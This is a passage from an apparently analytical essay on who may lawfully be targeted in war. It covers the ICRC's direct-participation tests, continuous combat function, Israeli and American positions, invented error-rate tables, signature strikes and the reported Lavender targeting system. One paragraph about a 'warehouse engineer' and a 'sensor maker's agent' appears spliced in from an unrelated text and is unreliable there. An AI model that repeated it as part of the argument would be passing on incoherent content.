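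Schmitt also weakens his own case a little. He wants to count benefits because war is usually zero-sum, but his reason for replacing "and" with "or" is that it sometimes is not. These claims are consistent, since he says only "usually". Still, the more often a third force harms one side without helping the other, the less reason there is to treat a benefit to one side as a harm to its enemy.

### When an act begins and ends

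A civilian loses protection only during the hostile act, so when the act begins and ends matters as much as what it is. The ICRC counts preparation for a specific hostile act, and travel to and from the place where it happens, as part of the act. It excludes preparation that only creates a general ability to fight, such as smuggling rifles or hiding them for later.

Ground crew who load bombs onto an aircraft for an attack are already taking part, even if the aircraft will not leave until the next day, will fly a great distance and has no chosen target until it is in the air. A crew that loads the same bombs onto a transport plane bound for another storehouse is not taking part. "Specific" therefore means that the act must be for a particular operation, even if no particular victim has been chosen.

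The outward journey begins when the person physically sets off to carry out the operation. The return ends when she has separated herself from it, for example by hiding her weapon and going back to other activities. Some experts disliked including the return because they feared it would invite unnecessary killing of people already on their way home. Others wanted to limit preparation to steps close to the fighting and easy to recognise, such as loading a gun. The civilian regains protection after each act and may lose it again with the next.

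### Two drivers and two bombs

The ammunition driver who divided the experts in 2003 is easier to judge as two separate cases. In the first, a civilian drives shells to a gun that is firing at the front. The shells will probably kill or wound enemy soldiers, so the delivery reaches the threshold of harm. The driver injures nobody himself, but supplying a gun in action is an integral part of the combat. The delivery also clearly has a belligerent nexus, because it gives one side the means to shell the other, even if the driver only wants his wages. He meets all three tests from the time he sets out until he has returned and turned to something else.

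Another civilian drives identical shells from the factory to a port. The shells may eventually kill the same soldiers, and the state is shipping them to win the war. But they still have to cross the sea, enter a storehouse and reach a gun, and they do not yet belong to any particular operation, so his driving fails the test of direct causation. The ICRC would let the enemy destroy his truck, provided the attacker counts his probable death as harm to a civilian.

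According to Schmitt, all the experts agreed that delivering ammunition to an active firing position counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, but they did not all agree about delivering it to the general area of operations. In 2007, an American military commission found that Salim Hamdan had taken a direct part by driving two surface-to-air missiles towards a battle that had already begun. It relied on how near he was to the battle in time and place, and on his record of earlier deliveries. The ICRC would accept his nearness as evidence, but it would not infer from his record what he was doing that day. No test will remove all doubt about a truck thirty kilometres from the guns, but the ICRC's tests identify the question to answer, which is whether the load is going to a particular fight.

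A person who plants a roadside bomb clearly meets all three tests. The bomb is likely to kill, he has put it where it will do so, and his aim is to hurt one of the parties to the conflict. He meets the tests even if no vehicle passes for a week. He is a lawful target while he plants the bomb and while he travels there and back.

The person who assembled the bomb in a workshop made a device that is just as likely to kill, and if she built it for the insurgents, its purpose is just as clear. But the ICRC says that assembling and storing such a device does not directly cause the harm, even if an unbroken chain of events connects the workshop to the explosion. On this view, she resembles a worker in an ammunition factory, whom almost everyone agrees the enemy may not target.

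Schmitt thinks that assembling the bomb is clearly direct participation. Few states, he writes, would hesitate to attack people they caught assembling such bombs. Insurgents plant them in secret, so the only chance to prevent the explosion may come at the workshop. Nearly all the experts who had military experience or worked for governments then at war also considered assembly direct participation. Schmitt distinguishes the bomb-maker from the munitions factory worker, who is far from the battlefield and does not know how, where or when anyone will use the ammunition.

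The ICRC's other examples support Schmitt more than its remark about workshops suggests. It accepts that preparing weapons for a specific hostile act is direct participation, and that loading bombs onto an aircraft can be part of a specific act before anyone has picked a target. An assembler building a device for tomorrow's ambush should therefore lose her protection, even if the ambushers have not yet chosen a road, while one adding to a stockpile should keep hers. The experts were divided over whether makers of improvised bombs sometimes do more than build capacity. A soldier watching the workshop through a drone's camera will often be unable to tell whether a bomb is meant for a specific attack or for a stockpile, and under the ICRC's presumption of protection the bomb-maker then remains protected.

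### Reporting apps and civilian hackers

Since 2022, Ukrainians have been able to report the positions of Russian troops to their government through a chatbot on their phones. The experts discussed an older case of this kind, in which a woman repeatedly looked into a building where soldiers had taken cover and showed the attacking forces where they were. The ICRC records that the decisive question was how important her information was for carrying out a concrete military operation. One comparison was to a fire control system, which aims a gun.

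By this standard, a person who reports a tank to a gun crew waiting for its coordinates takes a direct part in hostilities. Sending targeting information harms the enemy's operations, and the report is integral to the strike and plainly designed to help one side against the other. It is less clear that someone who photographs a parked convoy for an analysts' database takes a direct part. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in a 2008 appeal judgment that Schmitt quotes, listed transmitting military information for a belligerent's immediate use as direct participation, and merely gathering and transmitting such information as indirect. Israel's Supreme Court defined direct participation much more broadly, and would include anyone who collects intelligence on the army.

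An app makes this distinction hard to apply, because the two reports look the same. The sender may never learn whether her message went to a gun crew or was only filed. Enemy soldiers who see her holding a phone know even less, because they cannot tell whether she is reporting anything at all. Her participation is also very short. If she reports what she can see from her kitchen, it lasts only while she prepares and sends the report. Soldiers would seldom be able to identify her in time, and once she has put the phone down, they are not allowed to shoot her for what she sent. If she walks to a crossroads to find the tank for a planned strike, the walk also counts as participation.

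Hackers are easier to classify. Disabling a military computer network, or only gaining access to it, can meet the threshold of harm, and doing so from a distance does not make the causation indirect. Manipulating a civilian network meets the threshold only if it has military effects or is likely to cause death, injury or destruction. A volunteer who stops the trains carrying an army's reserves is therefore probably a participant, but one who crashes a cinema's booking site is not, even if he does it for patriotic reasons.

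The other rules apply fairly well to cyber attacks. When thousands of volunteers flood a military server with traffic, each can count as a direct participant even if the attack would succeed without them, as with the lookouts at the ambush. If criminals lock a defence contractor's files for their own profit, the attack lacks a belligerent nexus. A person whose hijacked laptop joins an attack without her knowledge is in the same position as the van driver who doesn't know about the bomb. Because a hacker doesn't need to travel, the ICRC treats him as participating only during the attack and the preparations that form part of it.

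This leaves an army little opportunity to attack the hacker himself, though that may not matter much. One expert whose comments Melzer summarised thought that outside close combat, attackers should concentrate on drones, computer systems and missile bases, and not necessarily on the civilians who operate them. Disabling a server stops the attack without anyone having to identify the hacker.

### Doubt, and the American alternative

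Many acts will remain uncertain under any of these tests. When in doubt, the ICRC presumes that a civilian is protected, whereas Schmitt would presume that she is participating. He argues that a civilian whose conduct is hard to classify has chosen to get close to the fighting, so she should bear the risk rather than the soldier she endangers. He also argues that civilians who know this will keep further away, which will make civilians as a whole safer. Israel's Supreme Court quoted an earlier version of the argument.

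Schmitt's argument depends on people having a choice, which the test does not require. He agrees with the ICRC that children and people forced to fight can be direct participants, but neither group can respond to the incentive as he hopes. The incentive also doesn't help someone whose conduct only looks doubtful from a distance, such as a farmer digging beside a road at night to clear a drain. Schmitt's presumption suits people who knowingly test the limits of the rule, but soldiers often cannot tell who those people are.

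The United States prefers to weigh several considerations together, as its Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* sets out. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) compares the Manual with the ICRC's approach. Under the Manual, participation includes combat and also acts that effectively and substantially contribute to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. The considerations include the harm the act does, its connection to the fighting, its purpose, its military significance and whether people traditionally regard the activity as military.

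Some of these considerations overlap with the ICRC's tests, and the ICRC also tells soldiers to look at all the circumstances. The important difference is that under the ICRC's approach, an act must meet all three tests to count as direct participation. Under the Manual, the considerations are weighed together, so great military significance can make up for a remote causal connection. The bomb assembler would probably be a target, and the mechanic at the forward airfield might be one too.

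Krebsbach, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, thinks that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight and lets people support an armed group as soldiers support an army without running a soldier's risks. He nevertheless asks how broadly the word "sustain" could be read. A list of considerations without fixed weights does not settle that question. A civilian who wants to stay safe cannot easily predict how an enemy officer will weigh the considerations, and a court will struggle to show afterwards that the officer weighed them wrongly.

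### Weapons, food and the moral importance of directness

A philosopher may accept that the ICRC's line is workable and still ask why a causal step should matter to whether someone may be killed. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer, who defended shooting the bathing soldier, instead distinguished people who make what soldiers need to fight from people who make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live. In his view, an enemy may attack munitions workers in their factory but not at home. Farmers who grow the army's food keep their immunity because they would do the same work for the same people in peacetime.

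The ICRC treats munitions workers and farmers alike. It regards both as people who maintain an army's capacity and holds that neither may be attacked directly, although an enemy may still bomb the munitions factory.

Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher, argues against Walzer in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (2009). She reasons that soldiers need food as well as rifles to kill, so if munitions workers are liable to attack because they supply something soldiers need to kill, farmers are not exempt merely because they supply food. For Fabre, liability depends on a person's responsibility for wrongful killing and how significant their contribution to it is.

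The ICRC protects both farmers and munitions workers, so Fabre's argument does not show that it treats them inconsistently. But how directly someone takes part in the fighting is no better a guide to their responsibility, or to the significance of their contribution, than Walzer's distinction is. Under the ICRC's tests, a fourteen-year-old whom fighters have forced to keep watch at an ambush may be a lawful target, while a physicist who willingly designs a weapon that could decide the war is not. Some of the ICRC's own experts doubted whether weapons scientists could remain protected in extreme cases, and mentioned the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

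Losing protection is not a punishment, so the boy can lose it even though he is innocent. The ICRC ties the loss to military necessity, but that does not explain why the physicist is safe, since killing him might help his enemy far more than killing the boy would. The reason for sparing him has to be the consequences of a rule that allowed killing him. Almost the whole population contributes something to a modern war, and if Fabre is right, an army that may kill the physicist for enabling others to fight would need a reason other than Walzer's to spare the farmer.

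## The case for function: a lasting fighting role, and how long protection is lost

Suppose a farmer goes out with a rebel group three or four nights a month to lay mines on an army supply road. Under the ICRC's three tests, he takes a direct part in hostilities on each of those nights, from the moment he sets out until he has hidden his tools and returned to farming. The rest of the time he has a civilian's protection, so an army that knows his name and address may arrest him at home but may not bomb the house. The soldiers who use the road have no such periods of protection, because IHL does not prohibit his group from attacking them even while they sleep.

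That may be tolerable if the man acts alone, but it is much less so if he is one of five hundred and a commander has already decided which road he will mine next month. Under the function criterion, he is treated as an adversary because of the job he holds, for as long as he holds it.

### Fighters without enlistment papers

A soldier's membership in the armed forces is defined by his country's law and shown by his uniform. Membership in some armed groups is nearly as clear. Gaggioli, in *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group*, mentions the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the FARC in Colombia, which had army-like structures and distinctive uniforms. Al-Qaeda, at the other extreme, is so loose a network that its own leaders may not know exactly who belongs to it. According to the ICRC, people rarely join such groups through any formal act beyond taking up a task, and they may join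 by choice, under compulsion or because of their clan.

The treaties do not settle whether members of organised armed groups in civil wars are civilians. During the negotiations over the 1977 protocol on civil wars, a committee agreed on a definition of civilians that excluded them, but the diplomats dropped it in a last-minute effort to simplify the text. The ICRC argues that they are still excluded. An article common to all four Geneva Conventions protects members of armed forces in a civil war once they have laid down their arms or can no longer fight, which implies that a fighter who merely pauses is not yet protected. This reading also avoids treating everyone in a rebel army as a civilian.

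Most states and specialists now accept that soldiers may attack members of armed groups much as they may attack members of armies. Gaggioli points out that no treaty provides for this and that it rests on an analogy with soldiers. A minority of writers hold that members may be attacked only while they directly participate in hostilities, although one of them, Noam Lubell, interprets that period broadly.

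### Continuous combat function

A rebel movement, like a state, has politicians, aid workers and sympathisers as well as fighters, and only its armed wing corresponds to an army. The ICRC therefore counts someone as a member of an organised armed group only if he has a *continuous combat function*. This is a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation in hostilities. Family ties and general affiliation are not enough, because soldiers could too easily misjudge or abuse such criteria.

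A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight for it holds such a role, and is therefore a member, before he does anything hostile. Gaggioli explains that "continuous" describes a person's place in the group, not how often he attacks, so someone whom the group has trained for a single suicide bombing also qualifies. A villager who joins an ambush on the spur of the moment and then goes home does not qualify, however many soldiers he killed. Someone who completes basic training and returns to ordinary life does not qualify either. The ICRC compares him to a reservist and considers him a civilian until the group calls him back.

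The definition excludes many people without whom the group could not fight. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists are not members, even if they work for the group full time. Nor are people who buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons outside specific operations, or who collect intelligence that is not tactical. The ICRC likens them to the contractors who accompany a state's army. They keep their protection unless they also take a direct part in the fighting, though working beside fighters makes them more likely to die in an attack on someone else.

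These exclusions follow from the test of direct causation. If none of the acts that make up a job would count as direct participation, the job is not a combat function. The dispute over the bomb-maker therefore applies here too. If Schmitt is right about her, a woman who regularly assembles roadside bombs for the group can be attacked at home in bed as well as at her workbench.

### The revolving door

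A civilian without a lasting fighting role loses protection during each hostile act and regains it afterwards, which lawyers call the revolving door. The ICRC calls this "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. Its main reason, which it also gives for tying participation to specific acts, is that nobody can reliably predict from a civilian's past whether he will fight again. Even a civilian who has fought three times may have done so under pressure, and he is not a military threat between acts. Until he fights again, the army may use force against him only under the rules for policing and self-defence.

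The ICRC accepts that this makes it harder for armies to respond, but thinks they can cope as long as the civilians' participation is spontaneous, sporadic or unorganised. Its experts disagreed about whether people who fight persistently should lose protection between acts (ICRC 2008). The prevailing view was that only membership could justify a continuous loss of protection.

Members of an armed group lose protection when they join and regain it only when they leave. If they regained it after every attack, they would have a large advantage over soldiers, whom they could attack at any time. Armed groups would then have a reason to organise themselves as farmers by day and fighters by night. The ICRC also fears that armies at this disadvantage would stop trusting the law and either stretch its exceptions or ignore it. Like Mavrodes's defence of sparing everyone outside the army, this argument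 is about the consequences of a rule and has little bearing on what any particular fighter deserves.

Membership ends when the person stops performing the function, even if he doesn't announce it. He can leave by staying away from the group for good and returning to civilian life, or by moving permanently to a political or administrative job. Two weeks at home between operations is not enough. If an attacker is unsure whether someone has left, the usual presumption of protection applies.

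The ICRC says that repeated participation does not show what a civilian will do next. But it also allows an army to infer a continuous combat function from repeated participation in support of a group, if the circumstances suggest a lasting role. These positions are compatible but in tension. Two men may each have taken part in four ambushes, yet only one of them may be open to attack while he sleeps. The army has to distinguish them by evidence about the group, such as who gives each man his orders and explosives. A commander's decision to send a man out next month is a better guide to what he will do than his record is. This seems the best argument for the function criterion, but it helps only an army that knows about the commander's decision.

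Whether Israel may lawfully attack someone who took part in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 can depend on whether he has a lasting fighting role. According to an analysis in Just Security, many of Israel's strikes on participants are almost certainly lawful, but some may not be. Under the ICRC's rules, Israel may attack a man who still fights for Hamas's armed wing, whether or not he crossed the border that day. The rules don't allow it to attack someone who followed the fighters through the fence, joined in the killing and went home with no role in any group, terrible as his acts were, but Israel may arrest him and put him on trial.

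### Rest as preparation

The Supreme Court of Israel had faced the problem of repeated attacks much earlier, in *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006). Two human rights organisations challenged the government's policy of killing people it held responsible for planning or carrying out attacks from the West Bank and Gaza. By the organisations' count, the strikes had killed close to 300 members of armed organisations and about 150 nearby civilians by the end of 2005. More than thirty other attempts had failed.

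The government asked the court to recognise a third category of "unlawful combatants", whom the army could attack like soldiers but who would have none of a soldier's privileges. The court found too little support for this category in treaties or custom. The fighters wore no fixed emblem and did not obey the laws of war, so they were civilians rather than combatants, and Israel could attack them only "for such time" as they took a direct part in hostilities. The court also rejected the government's argument that this time limit was not customary law and so did not bind Israel, which never joined the Protocol.

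Aharon Barak, who wrote the main judgment, interpreted the time limit broadly. A civilian who fights once or sporadically and later breaks away is protected from attack for what he did before. But a civilian who makes a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of attacks as part of his role in it may be attacked even during the short rests between them, because Barak regarded each rest as preparation for the next attack. Cases between these extremes need to be examined individually.

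The court thus reached much the same result as the ICRC while still calling the fighter a civilian. But Barak did not say how long a fighter can rest between attacks before he regains protection, so six months without an attack could mean either that he is resting or that he has left. The two approaches also treat a trained recruit who has never attacked anyone differently. He clearly loses protection under the ICRC's approach, but under the court's approach the army would have to show that he was already preparing for an attack, because he has no earlier attacks to rest from.

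Barak also attached conditions. The army needs thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what he does, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. It must arrest him instead of killing him if it can do so without too great a risk to its soldiers or to civilians nearby. After an attack there must be an independent investigation, and in suitable cases the state should compensate innocent civilians. The rule of proportionality still protects bystanders. The court therefore refused to declare such strikes always lawful or always unlawful. Citing its point about rest without the duty to arrest leaves out a limit that the judgment places on killing.

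### Boothby and the American position

Boothby (2010), in *And for Such Time As*, questions whether the time limit behind the revolving door is customary law and suggests that it binds only states that joined the Protocol. If he is right, a state outside the treaty could lawfully attack a civilian who fights repeatedly, even between fights, without showing that he belongs to a group. According to Ohlin (2011), in *Targeting Co-Belligerents*, Melzer replied that the treaty binds 169 states and that even Israel's court considers the rule customary. A state that stayed out is not bound just because many others joined. The Israeli ruling is the better reply, because the court applied the limit to its own government, which had made essentially the same argument as Boothby.

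The United States has not joined the Protocol either, and it rejects the revolving door. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), people engaged in a pattern of direct participation do not regain protection between acts, but those who have permanently stopped do regain it. The Manual's test of membership is also looser than the ICRC's. It allows American forces to attack people who are "sufficiently associated" with an armed group, whatever those people are doing at the time.

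The Obama administration went further in court cases about Guantánamo Bay detainees. According to Ohlin, it argued that al-Qaeda is an entirely military organisation whose members all help to plan, support or carry out attacks. Hamas and the Taliban also perform political or civilian functions, but on this view al-Qaeda has no civilian wing. If that is true, membership and combat function identify nearly the same people. But the argument includes "support", which the ICRC excludes, so it would also count al-Qaeda's bookkeepers as fighters.

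### The army's cook and the rebels' cook

Kenneth Watkin, a Canadian military lawyer, objects that the ICRC treats the two sides unequally. Under its guidance, an enemy may attack an army cook at any time, but a rebel group's cook only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. Krebsbach shares this objection. In *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Schmitt argues that the guidance repeatedly favours humanitarian concerns, and he expects states to view it sceptically as a result.

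Ohlin reports two replies from Melzer. The first is that soldiers are targets because of their formal status, so their jobs are irrelevant. This describes the asymmetry accurately but doesn't justify it. The second is that an army trains and arms its cooks and expects them to fight if they meet the enemy, so they have a continuous combat function too. This reply is better, but it fits badly with a footnote in the guidance Melzer wrote, which gives cooks as an example of people who have the right to fight but not necessarily a function that requires it.

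The second reply also narrows the disagreement. If training, a weapon and an expectation of fighting make an army cook a fighter, they make a rebel cook one too. In *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010), an American appeals court ruled on a detainee who said he had only cooked for a brigade in Afghanistan. He had also carried a brigade-issued rifle, and had retreated and surrendered on the brigade's orders. The court treated him as a functional member even though he had no membership card. The case was about whether the government could detain him, not whether soldiers could have shot him, but on Melzer's reasoning the rifle would matter to both questions.

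The remaining case is the rebel cook who is unarmed and not expected to fight. His closest counterpart on the government's side is a contractor's cook. An army that resents the inequality can therefore get the same protection for its kitchens by replacing uniformed cooks with civilians, although a group without uniforms gets it automatically.

Ohlin notes that one could remove the inequality in either direction, by exposing all the rebels' support staff to attack or by protecting soldiers who have no combat function. *Exploring the "continuous combat function" concept in armed conflicts* proposes applying the function test to state forces in civil wars. Gaggioli defends the ICRC's treatment of the rebel cook by arguing that killing cooks has little or no military value. She is probably right, but the same is true of army cooks, so her argument is a better reason to adopt Blum's proposal to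 spare them than to keep the current difference in treatment.

### Proving that someone holds the role

A person's function is harder to see than a uniform or an act, and the ICRC casebook acknowledges that people with a continuous combat function are very difficult to distinguish in practice from the civilians around them. The guidance suggests looking for uniforms, distinctive signs, certain weapons, or repeated participation that points to a lasting role.

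Gaggioli finds this advice puzzling because neither a uniform nor repeated participation directly indicates function. A uniform suggests that someone belongs to the group, but not what he does in it, and repeated participation is evidence of conduct. She also rejects basing membership on conduct or status. If membership meant only that someone kept fighting, it would add little to the rule on direct participation. If it depended on whom the group regards as a member, an enemy would seldom know who belonged, and groups such as the Islamic State have reasons to exaggerate by claiming attackers as their own.

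She therefore looks for something close to a contract, whether or not the person entered it freely. The group must have given him a mission in advance, and he must have taken it on. Good evidence would be that the group trained him to fight for it, supplied his weapons, chose his targets or helped him plan an attack, possibly over the internet. A pledge of allegiance is not enough, because it shows only his side of the arrangement. A group's later claim of responsibility for an isolated attack shows only the group's side, and should not normally make the attacker a member retroactively. Even a real attack may be only direct participation, which does not by itself make him a member.

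Gaggioli worries most about circumstantial evidence. She argues that staying a few days in a guest house that terrorists use, having relatives or friends in a group, living in territory it controls, or visiting an extremist mosque should never justify an attack, even in combination. Such facts might justify detaining someone while investigators learn more. She wants a narrower definition of membership for killing than for detention, sanctions or criminal prosecution, because otherwise the weaker standards of proof used in those settings could be applied to killing.

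Her test would also help with the warehouse engineer. If the sensor maker's agent found that the engineer had publicly corrected four suppliers in a year, it might infer that discrediting suppliers was her job, but she might equally be someone who likes testing sensors. Four accurate posts would not be evidence of a role, but an instruction from her employer to publish criticism before each price negotiation would be.

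If someone is both a political organiser and a commander, Gaggioli suggests asking which function predominates. If someone moves between roles, she would look at their function at the moment of the attack. Soldiers under fire can rarely investigate either question. The ICRC's experts observed that troops responding to an attack usually have to judge people by what they are doing, so their response would generally last only as long as the hostile act. Armies can use function mainly in planned operations, when they already have solid intelligence about a person's role.

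### Five ways to link a person to a group

Ohlin, an American law professor, starts by observing that hardly anyone threatens a state alone. An army attacks an individual because of his connection to an organisation, so it needs a principle for deciding which connections count. He compares five possible principles: direct participation, co-belligerency, membership, control, and complicity or conspiracy.

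Direct participation links people through what they contribute to the fighting, but lawyers disagree about how direct the contribution must be. Under co-belligerency, which comes from the law of neutrality, a state that helps one side in a war can become the other side's enemy, but it must first have the chance to declare itself neutral. Some American scholars would extend this to groups and individuals who fight alongside al-Qaeda. Ohlin replies that nobody offers a suspected terrorist a formal chance to declare neutrality. The court in *Al-Bihani* also rejected the extension, comparing it to treating a local lodge of Freemasons as a sovereign state.

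Under the control principle, the test would be whether the organisation directs the person's actions. International courts use versions of this test to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. The International Court of Justice required proof that the state directed the particular abuses, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted proof of general planning and supervision. Even the looser version leaves out many of the people the United States has attacked, because al-Qaeda's regional affiliates often run their own operations.

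Complicity and conspiracy come from criminal law and apply much more broadly. An accomplice gives help that makes a crime more likely, and a conspirator agrees to a joint plan. Ohlin argues that these principles are the most dangerous ones outside a courtroom, though they may seem the safest for civil liberties because they concern what a person has done. Criminal law can use broad definitions because the accused can contest the evidence before a neutral judge. The target of a drone strike has no such chance, and if armies used the same definitions, they could kill people for contributions that a court would examine for weeks.

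Ohlin prefers a functional criterion of membership, under which someone is a member if he receives and carries out orders from the group's hierarchy. He calls this a hybrid of status and conduct. He argues that the two are less distinct than they look, because even a soldier's status depends partly on his conduct, such as wearing a uniform and carrying his weapon openly. A status can usefully summarize conduct over a longer period if it reflects that conduct accurately.

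Ohlin's point about courtrooms is persuasive, and it counts against any broad conduct criterion that one party applies without a hearing. His claim that functional membership is fairly public is weaker. He reasons that terrorists want publicity for their cause and so cannot easily disown their group. But a group can advertise its attacks while hiding its members' names, and orders are usually secret. Ohlin grants that functional membership is much less transparent than formal membership.

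Secrecy also makes leaving difficult. Some American courts require a conspirator to repudiate the plot openly, to the other conspirators or to the authorities, before they accept that he has left. Ohlin would accept that a man has left if the facts that showed his membership have been absent for a sustained period and he no longer receives or carries out orders. This is fairer to someone who would risk his life by denouncing his former commanders, but it requires the army to notice that his involvement has stopped. From a drone, a farmer who has quit fighting for good looks the same as one who is resting between operations.

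## Which criterion leads to fewer wrongful attacks

An army watching a farmer from a drone will sometimes get him wrong, whichever criterion it uses. If it attacks members of the group, it may kill a man who has quit because it mistakes him for a member who is resting. If it attacks only people who are committing hostile acts, it may kill him because it thinks he is laying a mine when he is clearing a drain. Both attacks would be wrongful even by the army's own criterion, because the man does not meet it. The ICRC thinks predictions about what a civilian will do next are too often wrong, while defenders of status-based criteria think the same of frightened soldiers' judgments about what people are doing now.

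### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people in a district belong to an armed group, and an army writes a program to identify them from phone records and movements. The program flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000 people. That produces 900 correct flags and 990 wrongful ones, so more than half the people flagged are not members. When members are a small share of the population, even a low error rate among everyone else can produce more wrongful flags than correct ones.

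The army could look for hostile acts instead. Suppose 100 of the district's 100,000 people commit one on a given day. A detector using drone video catches half of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 99,900 people. It flags 50 people correctly and about 50 wrongly, and it misses 50 attackers.

In one day, the conduct criterion produces about a twentieth as many wrongful flags as the membership criterion. But the army could run the membership program once and keep the list, whereas it has to look for hostile acts every day. If errors are independent from day to day, the conduct detector's total wrongful flags will equal the membership program's after about 20 days.

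| | Membership, one run | Conduct, one day | Conduct, 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful flags | 990 | about 50 | about 1,000 |
| Missed members or attacks | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |

The 20-day figures assume that the number of attacks stays the same, and they can include the same person more than once.

Errors are seldom independent. A detector that mistakes night-time irrigation for mine-laying will keep flagging the same few farmers, so the number of different people it endangers will level off, and the conduct criterion would keep its advantage for longer. Wrongful flags from the membership list can also add up, because the army has to update the list as people join and leave the group. Three runs in 20 days could produce up to 2,970 wrongful flags if each run made new mistakes.

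The conduct criterion's initial advantage comes entirely from the assumption that its detector wrongly flags people at a twentieth of the membership program's rate. If both had an error rate of 1%, the conduct detector would wrongly flag 999 people on the first day. The lower rate is plausible for detecting rocket launches, which few other activities resemble, but much less plausible for detecting someone digging beside a road.

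The danger also depends on how long each wrongful flag exposes someone to attack. If a hostile act lasts an hour, 1,000 wrongful conduct flags expose people for a total of 1,000 hours. The 990 people wrongly on the membership list are exposed day and night, for a total of 475,200 hours over the same 20 days.

On the other hand, a membership flag lasts, so analysts have time to check it, whereas a soldier who thinks he sees someone laying a mine may have only minutes to decide. If analysts investigated every name on the list and cleared nine in ten of the wrongly flagged people, 99 of those people would remain, about as many as the conduct detector wrongly flags in two days. The membership criterion can therefore lead to fewer wrongful attacks than the conduct criterion, but only if the army checks the names before it attacks.

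### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

American and French forces have attacked people they took to be fighters based on their location and behaviour. In what the American military calls a signature strike, the attacker does not know the targets' identities and relies on behaviour that looks suspicious. *Rethinking direct participation in hostilities and continuous combat function* (Mignot-Mahdavi, 2023) examines four strikes for which the two countries selected targets without, as far as is known, seeing them fight.

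On 17 March 2011, an American drone killed between 40 and 50 men in Datta Khel, in north-west Pakistan. The men were holding a government-approved jirga, a traditional assembly that settles disputes. They had met over two days, carried weapons and sat in circles to talk. American officials insisted that they were terrorists, and one dismissed the idea that the gathering was innocent.

On 3 January 2021, French forces struck a gathering near the village of Bounty in Mali. A drone had followed two people on a motorcycle to a group of about forty men, and the French military said it had watched the area for over an hour and a half and ruled out the presence of women and children. United Nations investigators concluded that the strike killed 22 people, 19 of them civilians. A wedding had taken place, and by local custom men and women spend part of the celebrations apart. France maintained it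 had hit only legitimate targets.

The other two strikes involved buildings. In 2015, the American-led coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, which it believed were a car-bomb factory. In 2017, an American strike killed about forty people at a mosque in Al-Jinah, Syria. American officials said the strike had hit a meeting of al-Qaeda members, but a UN commission found that American forces had not understood that worshippers gathered there every Thursday.

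Mignot-Mahdavi argues that the ICRC's function criterion does too little to prevent such strikes. It allows an army to attack a trained recruit who has never fought, and it does not specify what evidence is enough to show that someone has a lasting combat role. A 2016 American executive order similarly let officials consider whether a person gave or carried out orders in a group, or had done things that "reliably connote meaningful integration" into it. Mignot-Mahdavi would require evidence that the person had repeatedly taken part in violence, and further evidence of a continuing role.

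Four strikes that went wrong are not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody has counted the comparable strikes that hit the right people. Mignot-Mahdavi acknowledges that the four show only what the function criterion can lead to, and that the two governments did not necessarily rely on the ICRC's version of it. Some of the evidence behind the strikes is also secret. She infers that Razzo's habit of watching car reviews on YouTube probably made him look like a bomb-maker.

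The function criterion would have protected the wedding guests if France had applied it correctly, because being an adult man at a gathering in a dangerous region is not a lasting combat role. But such mistakes are easier to make under this criterion, because it lets an army rely on indirect evidence about people who are doing nothing hostile.

Mignot-Mahdavi's stricter version would probably prevent some of these errors, but it would also rule out attacks on some people who are a real threat. A group member trained for a single suicide bombing will never have a record of repeated attacks. The army could still stop him while he was travelling to the attack or carrying it out, but it could not attack him the night before for being a member.

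### Misread acts and missed attackers

The strikes at Datta Khel and Bounty are also evidence against relying on observation. At Bounty, the French drone crew had plenty of time to watch and was apparently right that only men were present, but it misunderstood what they were doing. An army that applies a conduct criterion uses the same cameras and has no better knowledge of local wedding customs. Mignot-Mahdavi notes that people in areas with little security often carry weapons openly for self-defence.

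A strict reading of the ICRC's three tests would have protected both groups, since sitting in a circle with a rifle harms no one. But the ICRC also counts preparation for a specific attack as part of the attack. An observer who believes that armed men are planning a raid for that night can therefore make the same mistake under the conduct criterion.

An American strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a clearer example of misread conduct. Drone operators followed a white car for about eight hours, saw the driver loading containers into it, and concluded that he was preparing to bomb the airport. The driver worked for an aid organisation and the containers held water. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks later. An attack on the airport three days earlier had killed many people, and the operators feared another.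 If the car had contained a bomb, waiting could have led to more deaths.

A criterion can also err by missing attackers. In the invented district, the conduct detector misses 50 attacks a day, and some of those attacks will kill people who have done nothing to lose their protection. If all the attackers come from the group's 1,000 members and each member is equally likely to attack, arresting the 900 members the program correctly identified would cut attacks from 100 a day to about 10. This is the best factual argument for acting on membership. It would be much stronger for arrests than for killing, because the army could release the 990 people it wrongly arrested.

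The ICRC's presumption that a person is protected in case of doubt reduces wrongful attacks but lets more attackers through. An army that reverses the presumption stops more attackers but wrongly attacks more people. Comparing the two criteria's error rates therefore requires specifying how much doubt an attacking force may act on.

### Lavender

In April 2024, Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* that Israel had been using an AI system to list suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians for possible air strikes in the early weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

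The interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) describes the reported design of a system that combines phone locations, camera footage, payments, family relationships and other data on people in Gaza. The system starts from a few people whom the army has confirmed to be militants, calculates how closely everyone else resembles them, and gives each person a score from 1 to 100. The army then chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. This method is called positive-unlabeled learning because it learns from confirmed cases of one kind and from many people whose status is unconfirmed. A lower threshold catches more militants but also more civilians, so the error rate depends partly on where the army sets it.

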